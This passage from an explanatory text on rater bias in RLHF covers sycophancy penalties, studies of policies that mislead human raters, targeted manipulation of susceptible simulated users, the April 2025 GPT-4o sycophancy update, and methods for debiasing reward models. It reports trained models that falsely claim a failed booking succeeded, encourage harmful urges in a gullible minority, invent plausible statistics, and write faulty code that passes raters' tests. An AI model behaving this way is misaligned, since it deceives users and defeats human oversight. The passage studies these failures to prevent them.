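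### A penalty on agreement

The same analysis yields a correction. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with it:

λ = max(0, (1/η) × log(m_agree / m_correct))

Here m_agree is the average of exp(ηr) over the base model's agreeing answers, and m_correct is the same average over its corrections. In the worked example, the ratio of m_agree to m_correct is exp(0.5η), so λ is 0.5 at any optimisation strength. This value cancels the bonus exactly and keeps agreement at 30%.

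Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty is the smallest correction that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the base model, it produces the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. It does not remove the sycophancy already in the base model.

Computing a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts that contain false beliefs. Both versions need a detector for agreement and some way of knowing that the belief is false. Knowing that the belief is false is harder, and the same difficulty made simple corrections to finished reward models fail. A policy could also learn to exploit the detector's errors, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing that the detector classifies as neutral.

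Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. They did not train a policy with their own penalty. They leave to future work whether the minimal correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training than cruder corrections do.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

The formula predicts that a policy will drift towards whatever its reward model favours. It doesn't predict whether the policy will also fool people, since the policy might exploit quirks of the reward model that any person would notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether policies fool human raters.

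In one task, the policy, built on Llama 2, answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge whether the choice was right. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one trained on judgments of similar arguments. In the other task, which was programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

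| Training reward | Rise in raters' approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. Raters seemed to try no less hard after the policy's training, since they still used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs. The trained policy invented more plausible statistics and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote.

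For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, rather than using a learned reward model. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. They had, in effect, written down a weakness in how raters check code. The policy's wrong programs then passed the raters' own tests, which the policy had never seen during training, because those tests were similarly simple.

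For comparison, they also trained policies on correctness itself and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters accepted wrong answers much less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, because the same kind of training with a better reward largely avoided it.

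The story results now look much weaker as evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories to about 480 tokens before passing them to the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to give answers that sounded correct.

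Chandna and colleagues re-ran the setting that used the general reward model, with a newer language model, full stories for both models, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the text missing from the original run but kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The language model or the prompt must therefore have mattered as well, although they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text.

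Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or re-run the other two settings. In the programming task, the cuts were less severe and affected about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because hurried human judges can't check everything either, but the original paper never mentions it. The human results still show that a policy trained this way can mislead people, but they are a poor guide to how much a policy from a well-built training process would. Chandna and colleagues do accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

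In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the study's Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

*RLHS* (2025) tested a remedy: collecting feedback in hindsight, after a simulation of the answer's consequences. In a study with online participants, a policy trained this way beat one trained by ordinary RLHF on both true utility and hindsight ratings. As in the comparison trained on correctness, a convincing wrong answer gains less when the reward depends on the outcome.

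### Policies that single out susceptible users

A policy trained on paid raters' judgments usually has no information about the person who will judge it, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many raters share. Users reveal much more about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

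In one setting, the policy tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the policy learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a therapy-style chatbot about urges such as drug use or theft and rewarded encouragement. The policy learned to give it within a few rounds of training, even though it started from a safety-trained model.

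Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The susceptible users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible, but the result held without that hint.

Such a small minority is enough because the formula applies separately to each prompt, and the prompt includes any information the policy has about the user. In the earlier example at η = 4, suppose the harmful answer scores 0.5 higher with susceptible users and 0.5 lower with everyone else. Its rate rises from 30% to 76% among the susceptible 2% and falls to about 5% among the rest. Across all users it falls from 30% to 7%, so a developer who looked only at the average would see a large improvement.

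Standard tests did not detect the problem in these experiments either. After training with 2% susceptible users, the policy scored no differently from the original model on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. Mixing in safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm.

Filtering worked somewhat better but could also backfire. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking policy stopped lying about its success and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. The filter was less likely to catch this tactic.

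Williams and colleagues also let a trained policy write out its reasoning before it answered, which it had not done in training. The reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it sometimes described manipulating the user for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as proof of intent, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers. Training had rewarded the harmful answers without any written plan, so the policy did not need one to produce them.

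The main limitation is that every user was simulated, and the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable. They concede that some of it is unrealistic for most people, but argue that a small minority of real users who respond this way would be enough for a policy to learn to exploit them. The ratings also went directly into training, without a separate reward model. The experiments therefore show that a policy can learn to target people through their feedback, but not how often this would happen with a reward model trained on real users' ratings.

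### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The company said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

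In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explained that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

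When developers combine several rewards, the difference between two responses' combined scores is the weighted sum of the differences under each reward. Suppose the main reward scores agreeing with the user 0.5 lower than correcting them, and user ratings score it 1.0 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined reward scores correction 0.2 higher. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores agreement 0.1 higher, so optimisation pushes the policy towards agreement. These weights are invented, because neither account gives the real ones, but they show how a modest change to a mixture of rewards could have reversed its effect on sycophancy.

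Most of the checks before release would not have caught this. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its other automated tests looked good. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in such a trial. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users seemed to like it.

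The episode is good evidence that a deployed system can become sycophantic without anyone asking it to, since OpenAI's written guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy. It is much weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the effect of the user ratings can't be separated from that of memory or the new data. The accounts also don't specify whether the ratings first trained a reward model or entered the reward some other way, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery users had rewarded and how much a reward model had added.

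## How can a preference learner represent rater bias explicitly?

A bias-aware preference learner needs some description of how raters make errors. It can add a term for a named feature, such as length, to the score, give each rating its own reliability, or model what the rater believed about the answer. The padded-answer example is a useful test of all three methods. The padded answer is worth 0.4 less than the short one, but raters' choices make it look worth 0.2 more. A method succeeds if it recovers the true gap of −0.4 from those choices.

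### A second score for length

In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave a reward model two outputs, or heads. One head scores the answer's quality, r, and the other scores the effect of its length, b. Both read the same internal state, and the training loss uses their sum:

−log logistic([r + b](chosen) − [r + b](rejected))

This loss can't determine the split between r and b, because moving a point from one to the other leaves the sum unchanged. Two further terms determine it. The first penalises any correlation between r and token count, and rewards a correlation between b and token count. The second pushes the two heads to use different parts of the internal state. After training the reward model, the developer discards b and trains the policy on r alone.

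In the padded example, the raters' choices fix the sum at +0.2. If long answers in the data are no better on average than short ones, the correlation penalty moves the whole length bonus of 0.3 per 100 tokens into b. The length head then scores the padded answer 0.6 higher, and the quality head scores it 0.4 lower, which is correct.

Now suppose that longer answers in the data really are better, by 0.1 for every 100 tokens. The penalty moves this effect into b as well, because it does not distinguish real quality gains from rater bias. The length head now scores the padded answer 0.8 above the other answer, and the quality head scores it 0.6 below, which understates its quality.

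Chen and colleagues trained their reward model on 22,065 human comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students compared answers from policies matched for average length and preferred those from the policies trained with the quality head.

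The quality head still favoured longer answers. It agreed with the raters on 82.4% of pairs where they had chosen the longer answer, but on only 45.4% where they had chosen the shorter one. Since raters chose the longer answer about 66% of the time, the quality head must have picked it in roughly 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model.

A score can be uncorrelated with length and still favour longer answers. One possible reason is that the penalty measures correlation across a batch of answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 100 tokens that score 1.0 and 2.0, and another has answers of 300 and 350 tokens that score 0.8 and 1.8. The correlation between score and length across the four answers is zero, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so the model can lower every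 score for a prompt that tends to get long answers without contradicting the raters' choices.

In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues deal with these prompt-level offsets by adding a head that estimates the average score of answers to each prompt, then subtracting that estimate from the reward. In one of their examples, the user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scores a technology article slightly above an advertisement, while their version scores the advertisement higher.

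The subtraction takes the same number off the score of every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't alter their order and cannot have caused this change. The change must come from training, where the method also penalises scores that stray far from the prompt's average. The bias the method targets arises from something the raters' comparisons leave undetermined, so it isn't really the raters' own.

### Estimating the bonus afterwards

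Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, start from a finished reward model and don't retrain it. They assume that its score is the sum of a sound reward and a bias that depends only on one measurable feature. For length, the simplest version of the method takes three steps:

1. Score a large set of answers with the reward model.
2. For each of the two answers being compared, average the scores of all answers of similar length.
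3. Subtract the difference between these two averages from the difference between the answers' own scores.

Suppose answers about as long as the short one average 2.0, and answers about as long as the padded one average 2.6. The estimated length bonus is then 0.6, and the corrected gap is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

The result depends on which answers count as similar in length. A narrow range of lengths may contain too few answers to give a stable average, and a wide one mixes answers with different bonuses. The main version of the method therefore fits a short line around each length, giving more weight to answers close to that length and less to outliers. Calibrating 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

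The method needs plenty of answers at each length and a bonus that changes smoothly with length. It also assumes that the true difference in quality between two answers averages zero, whatever their lengths. This last assumption is the doubtful one. If longer answers in the data are better on average, the method subtracts some of their real advantage, just as the two-headed model does.

On the other hand, the correction removes length effects whatever their source. Suppose the reward model adds its own bonus of 0.5 for padding to all answers of that length, on top of the raters' 0.6. The raw gap is then +0.7 and the averages differ by 1.1, so the corrected gap is still −0.4. The 1.1 combines both sources, so it isn't an estimate of the raters' own bias.

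Huang and colleagues tested the fitted correction on 33 public reward models, where it reduced the average strength of the rank correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character reduced it only to 0.21, partly because reward models use different scales, so the same penalty can have a large effect on one model and almost none on another. Combining the fixed penalty with the fitted correction raised average performance on the RewardBench test by 3.1 points. For models that already had little length bias, the fitted correction rarely changed which response scored higher.

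### Fitting the shape of the bias

A two-headed model that penalises simple correlation treats the effect of length as roughly linear. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduce FiMi-RM, which fits a curve instead. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased. They then train a small neural network to predict that model's score from the answer's length alone. The network's predictions show how the score changes with length.

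In their experiments, the curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and more slowly from 100 to 200. Beyond that, length had no clear effect. A line fitted to short answers would therefore greatly overestimate the bonus for adding 200 tokens to an already long answer.

Zhao and colleagues retrain the reward model rather than simply subtracting the curve from the score. The new loss combines the Bradley-Terry loss with a penalty on any correlation between the score and the curve. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the curve is updated as the reward model changes.

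In the padded example, the curve is a straight line by construction and rises by 0.6 between the two answers. Retraining discourages the reward model from following that rise while still fitting it to the raters' choices. If this works, the padded answer gets the lower score, though the gap may not be exactly −0.4.

On comparisons from Anthropic's ratings data, the ordinary reward model agreed with 80.1% of raters' choices when they had picked the longer answer and 58.7% when they had picked the shorter one. FiMi-RM brought these figures closer together, to 71.2% and 67.4%. Its overall accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 70.8% for the ordinary model. This lower accuracy may not be a flaw, because if raters are biased, a score with the bias removed should predict their choices less well.

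Zhao and colleagues also tried the reward model in best-of-8 selection. In a comparison that adjusts for length, its choices had a win rate of 72.8%, against 70.3% for the ordinary reward model. The researchers acknowledge that people may truly prefer longer answers in some cases, such as when a user asks for detail, so the correct correlation with length may not be zero.

| Method | What it estimates | How it removes the bias |
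|---|---|---|
| *ODIN* | A second score that tracks length | Discards the second score before training the policy |
| Length calibration (Huang and colleagues) | The average score at each length | Subtracts the difference between averages |
| FiMi-RM (Zhao and colleagues) | A curve that predicts the score from length | Retrains the reward model until its score stops following the curve |

All three methods require the developer to name length in advance. Huang and colleagues also applied their calibration to formatting, by counting headers, lists and bold text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) re-tested length calibration and found that it gained accuracy on some pairs by losing it on others. The paper's own method targets five named features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation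 marks and bold text. It finds the individual neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with each feature, and fixes them at their median values whenever the reward model scores an answer. This affects fewer than 2% of the neurons.

A program can count each of these features without understanding the answer, but it can't count misplaced agreement that way. The linear correction of Fein and colleagues also failed on misplaced agreement. Rewards made of named criteria have a similar limit, because they too leave out whatever the developer did not think to name.

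### A reliability for every rating

Instead of naming a feature, a learner can try to recognise individual ratings that look biased and give them less weight. Horter and colleagues do this by letting the rationality parameter β vary from one rating to the next. An AI judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rating then gets

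β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. Taking k = 10 and θ = 0.5 as an illustration:

| Estimated probability of bias (D) | Reliability of the rating (β) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 |

The reward model trains on the usual loss, with the score difference multiplied by each rating's own β: −log logistic(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))). When two answers start with equal scores, a rating with D = 0.1 produces a gradient on those scores about 55 times as large as a rating with D = 0.9 does.

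The judge assesses the rater's choice as well as the situation. In the Linda problem, for example, people read about a politically active woman and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be both a bank teller and a feminist. Most choose the second, though it can't be more probable than the first. A rater who chooses the first gets a low D and a high β, even though the question tends to elicit bias.

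This detail matters a great deal, as the padded example shows. The rater picks the padded answer 55% of the time. Suppose the judge gives every one of those choices a D of 0.9 and every choice of the short answer a D of 0.1. The table compares the gap that a reward model would learn with enough ratings:

| Treatment of the ratings | Padded minus short |
|---|---|
| β = 1 for every rating | +0.2 |
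| β = 0.02 for every rating of this pair | +11 |
| β = 0.02 for choices of the padded answer, 0.98 for choices of the short one | −4.5 |
| True gap | −0.4 |

Lowering β for the whole pair leaves the padded answer ahead because the majority still favours it, and the learner fits a 55% majority from very unreliable raters by inferring a huge difference in quality. Only the method that lets β differ between the two choices reverses the order. Horter and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment on a small dataset. The trained model gave 9.9% correct answers when β was fixed at 1, 9.4% when β depended only on the scenario, and 54.6% when β depended on the choice.

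The method ranks the two answers correctly but greatly exaggerates the gap between their rewards. An unbiased rater would also have picked the padded answer 40% of the time, through ordinary error. The judge discounts those picks almost entirely too, so the ratings that still count are almost unanimous. A reward model would probably not reach −4.5, since it trains for a limited time and must fit many pairs at once. But the exaggeration is still a concern when a developer adds this reward to others, because the size of the gap then determines which reward prevails when they disagree.

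### How well discounting worked

Horter and colleagues ran their main experiment on CogBias, a set of about 29,000 multiple-choice questions covering 29 cognitive biases. They reduced each question to two answers, one correct and one that fitted the bias. For every label that preferred the correct answer, they created three that preferred the biased one. They trained reward models on these labels, using k = 30 and θ = 0.40, and then used the models' rewards to train Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model.

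| Training | Correct answers on 2,900 test questions |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Biased labels, fixed β | about 1.8% |
| Biased labels, β varying by rating | 67.6% |

The formula for optimisation predicts the collapse to 1.8%. A three-to-one majority gives the biased answer a reward advantage of log 3, or about 1.1. The experiment used a KL coefficient of 0.04, which corresponds to an optimisation strength η of 25. At that strength, even a much smaller advantage would have led the policy to choose the biased answer almost every time. Changing the fixed value of β made no difference, and neither did using random values.

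With equal numbers of correct and biased labels, the method raised accuracy from 47.9% to 82.7%. With five biased labels for each correct one, accuracy still reached 53.5%. The effect was smaller but clear on another language model, Qwen3-8B, where accuracy rose from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed.

Horter and colleagues simulated these biased choices rather than collecting them from people. They relabelled questions that psychologists and other researchers had designed to have a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. In real ratings, a rater may have several reasons for one choice, and many prompts have no agreed answer against which to check the judge. The experiment is good evidence that discounting works when the bias is recognisable, but it gives little evidence about how often real bias would be recognisable.

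The results depended heavily on how well the judge recognised the bias. The judge for CogBias was a small language model, which identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time. For the 21 biases where its accuracy was above 85%, the method raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points over fixed-β training. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one point. A poor judge did not make the results worse than fixed-β training, but there was little room for them to get worse because fixed-β training had already brought the trained model's accuracy close to zero.

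Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's estimates until its accuracy fell to 57%. Correct discounts were still, on average, 1.12 times as large as mistaken ones. They calculated this ratio from the β values without training new models, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison across biases.

For each type of bias, the researchers also tested the judge on 20 labelled examples and inverted its estimates where it reliably picked the wrong answer. A developer who uses this method on a bias that nobody has studied won't have those labels.

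Discounting also shares a limit with any other change to β. A choice of the padded answer counts for less, but it still counts in that answer's favour, so the learner can't use it as evidence about the short answer's merits. If length is known to add 0.6 and the padded answer wins only 55% of the time, a model with separate terms for r and b can infer that the padded answer is worse. With β alone, the learner can reach that conclusion only if enough raters resisted the bias.

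### What raters can check

Some raters make mistakes because they don't know enough or don't have time to check. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a person's feedback is likely to match their true preferences, given their knowledge and judgment. Horter and colleagues describe this work as estimating the difficulty of the rating task from signals such as clicks, time spent or a model's prediction. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted preference models gave factuality more weight than existing methods did.

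Their approach assesses the conditions of a rating, whereas the scenario-only version of the method by Horter and colleagues failed. That may be because every question in the experiment had a biased majority, which left no trustworthy comparisons to rely on. Suppose instead that half the raters of the padded pair are hurried and choose the padded answer 55% of the time, while the other half have time to read carefully and choose it 40% of the time. An ordinary reward model pools them and learns a gap of −0.1. If the learner gives hurried raters a β of 0.1 and careful ones a β of 1, it learns a gap of −0.38, which is close to the true value.

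This estimate is much better than the −4.5 from discounting suspicious choices, because the learner weights each rating without regard to which answer won. It therefore keeps the careful raters' ordinary errors along with their correct choices, and the mix of the two indicates the size of the gap. This method requires knowing which raters were careful.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a version of Bradley-Terry that uses AI judges' ratings to jointly learn a ranking of answers and the reliability of each judge, without any human labels. This should help when one judge is erratic and the others are sound. If all the judges favor padded answers, however, they will agree with one another, and the learner will have no evidence that any of them is unreliable.

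### What raters believe

A person who has been misled may be perfectly consistent, and may want exactly what a better-informed person would want. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this by supposing that raters judge what they believe happened. In terms of two answers, the choice rule becomes

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(V(what the rater believes about A) − V(what the rater believes about B)))

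V is the value the rater would place on an answer with those contents. The systematic part of the rater's error now comes from false beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions ordinary RLHF produces policies that make their performance look better than it is, take unnecessary steps to make a good impression, or both.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops the corresponding way of learning from such ratings. In one example, a robot hand only appears to grasp a ball because it is between the ball and the camera. An ordinary learner infers from the raters' approval that this hand position deserves a reward. A learner with a model of the raters' beliefs can infer that they approve of grasping the ball and that this hand hasn't grasped it.

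To apply the idea to padding, suppose each useful point in an answer adds 0.5 to its value and each 100 tokens of filler subtracts 0.2. Both answers make two useful points, so the short one is worth 1.0 and the padded one, with 200 tokens of filler, is worth 0.6. The hurried rater mistakes some of the filler for substance and believes the padded answer contains the equivalent of 2.4 useful points and no filler, so they value it at 1.2.

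| | Useful points | Filler (tokens) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, actual and believed | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Padded answer, actual | 2 | 200 | 0.6 |
| Padded answer, as the rater believes it to be | 2.4 | 0 | 1.2 |

An ordinary reward model learns that 200 tokens of filler are worth +0.2. A learner that knows what the rater believed can instead attribute the same choice to the rater's liking for useful points, then score the padded answer on the two points it actually contains. This removes the false bonus but doesn't get all the way to 0.6, because the rater never noticed any filler and so their choices carry no information about how much they dislike it. Any penalty for filler, including zero, would fit the ratings equally well.

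Lang and Forré work out when this kind of ambiguity remains and when it disappears. In a linear version of the example, each row of a table E lists what the rater believes one answer contains, and w lists the value of each feature. The rater's scores are then Ew, and two sets of values, w and w′, fit the ratings equally well if E(w − w′) = 0. Here the column for filler is all zeros, so any value for filler fits the ratings. If raters notice the filler in some other answers, that column is no longer all zeros. As long as filler and useful points don't always rise and fall together, the learner can then infer both values and penalize filler even where raters missed it.

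Modeling raters' beliefs is the most informative of the explicit designs and the hardest to build. A developer would have to know what raters believed about each answer, including the answers that misled them. Lang and Forré relax this requirement through "belief model covering", which lets the learner use a belief model broad enough to stand in for the rater's exact one. They suggest that such a model might come from the internal representations of large pretrained models, which may already represent much of what people notice and believe. The proposal is preliminary, and the proofs don't show that any particular language model would be broad enough.

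### Fitting a bias instead of removing it

A learner can also use a model of human psychology without trying to correct the raters. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and become less sensitive to further changes as the gains or losses grow.

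KTO trains the policy directly on answers people have marked as desirable or undesirable, without a separate reward model or paired answers. The training objective passes each answer's implied reward through a curve that flattens out on both sides of a reference point. Separate weights for desirable and undesirable answers let a developer make losses count for more than gains. KTO aims to increase the value people perceive, so the psychological model becomes part of what the policy optimises.

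If a hurried rater marks the padded answer as desirable, KTO therefore makes the policy more likely to write similar answers, which reinforces the rater's bias instead of correcting it. The objective does not separate the appeal of the filler from the quality of the answer, and Ethayarajh and colleagues did not design it to do so.

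## Can ratings alone show what is bias and what is preference?

Every explicit design needs some way to decide which part of a rater's choice to keep, and in the padded example the ratings alone aren't enough to decide this. Raters would choose the padded answer 55% of the time if they valued it 0.4 less than the short one but had a length bias of 0.6 in its favor. They would also choose it 55% of the time if they valued it 0.2 more and had no bias.

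More ratings of the same kind would measure the combined gap of 0.2 more precisely, but wouldn't show how much of it is bias and how much is preference. Varying the length doesn't help either. If each 100 tokens of filler lowers the true reward by 0.2 and adds 0.3 in bias, raters will behave at every length exactly like unbiased raters who value each 100 tokens of filler at +0.1. A developer with a million such comparisons could estimate the +0.1 very accurately and still not know whether to reward filler or penalise it.

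### Why any reward can fit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward R, which measures how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. For a rater, it is whatever turns the values of two answers into a choice between them. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the behaviour we observe.

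For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Further observation can't help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. The reward can be anything, so this ambiguity is more serious than doubling a reward or adding a constant to it, which leaves the person's preferences in the same order. Whatever an AI system then does on the person's behalf, its shortfall under some reward that fits the evidence is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

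Preferring simple explanations does not rule out a planner that ignores what the person wants, even though such a planner seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. By this measure, three absurd pairs of planner and reward are among the simplest that fit the person's choices. The last column of the table loosely adapts these pairs to the padded answer, where choices are partly random.

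| Planner | Reward | Padded-answer version |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does what the person does | Zero for everything | The rater values both answers equally and picks the padded one 55% of the time out of habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The rater values the padded answer 0.2 more and has no bias |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The rater values the padded answer 0.2 less and tends to choose against their own wishes |

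If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward reproduces it, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each pair in the table is close to this minimum complexity, because it adds only a few lines of program to a description of the behaviour.

A fourth pair is more troubling because its reward is the opposite of what the person wants. The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. This means −p(−R) = p(R), so the reversed planner and reward produce the same behaviour as the true pair. In the padded example, the true gap of −0.4 becomes +0.4. The reversed rater counts this advantage against the padded answer and then adds the usual 0.6 for length, which again gives 0.2. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its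 exact opposite.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as negation are short, because someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones. A true account would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their argument seems plausible, but the reversed pair would remain a problem even if the argument were wrong.

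### What a learner has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't provide them. People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree that a friend has acted against her own interests. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone.

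An ordinary reward model assumes that raters want whatever they tend to choose. This is also a strong normative assumption, much like the one in the second row of the table.

Looking at how someone reached a decision can sometimes help show what they prefer. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a very strong poker hand, Bob is playing as if his were stronger, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. Her reasoning would show which she wanted, but only if we knew what each part of it referred to, and we usually don't know that for a human brain.

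Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). Even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, we would still have to work out what the person wants. A perfect model of their behaviour would let an AI system imitate them, mistakes included, but to do better than them it must know which of their actions are mistakes. Making the model more accurate doesn't identify the mistakes, because a model that predicts them is more accurate than one that leaves them out.

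Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. The argument needs some adjustment for reward learning, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a policy can write better answers than its raters could. But if the raters' choices favour the padded answer over the short one, training that takes those choices at face value still does not push the policy towards the short one.

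A wrong reward can predict behavior almost perfectly. In *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors would make it less accurate than the first.

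In one simulation, a learner observed Alice putting off a tedious paper until the last of nine days. One version of the learner modeled her as rational apart from random noise, and after six days it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about finishing. Another version allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present, and it never reached that conclusion. Both versions had the same observations, so the difference came from their assumptions about Alice.

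### Learning the bias from demonstrations

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner has to assume. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some demonstrators planned well, some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half also acted with random noise.

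The learner used a neural network as its planner. It adjusted the network until the network reproduced the demonstrators' behaviour, and adjusted its estimate of the rewards in the same way. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then planned the best route under the inferred reward and measured how much true reward that route earned.

| What the learner assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
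|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The demonstrator's reward is known in 7,000 of the tasks | 89.5% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal, with details learned from data | 86.4% |
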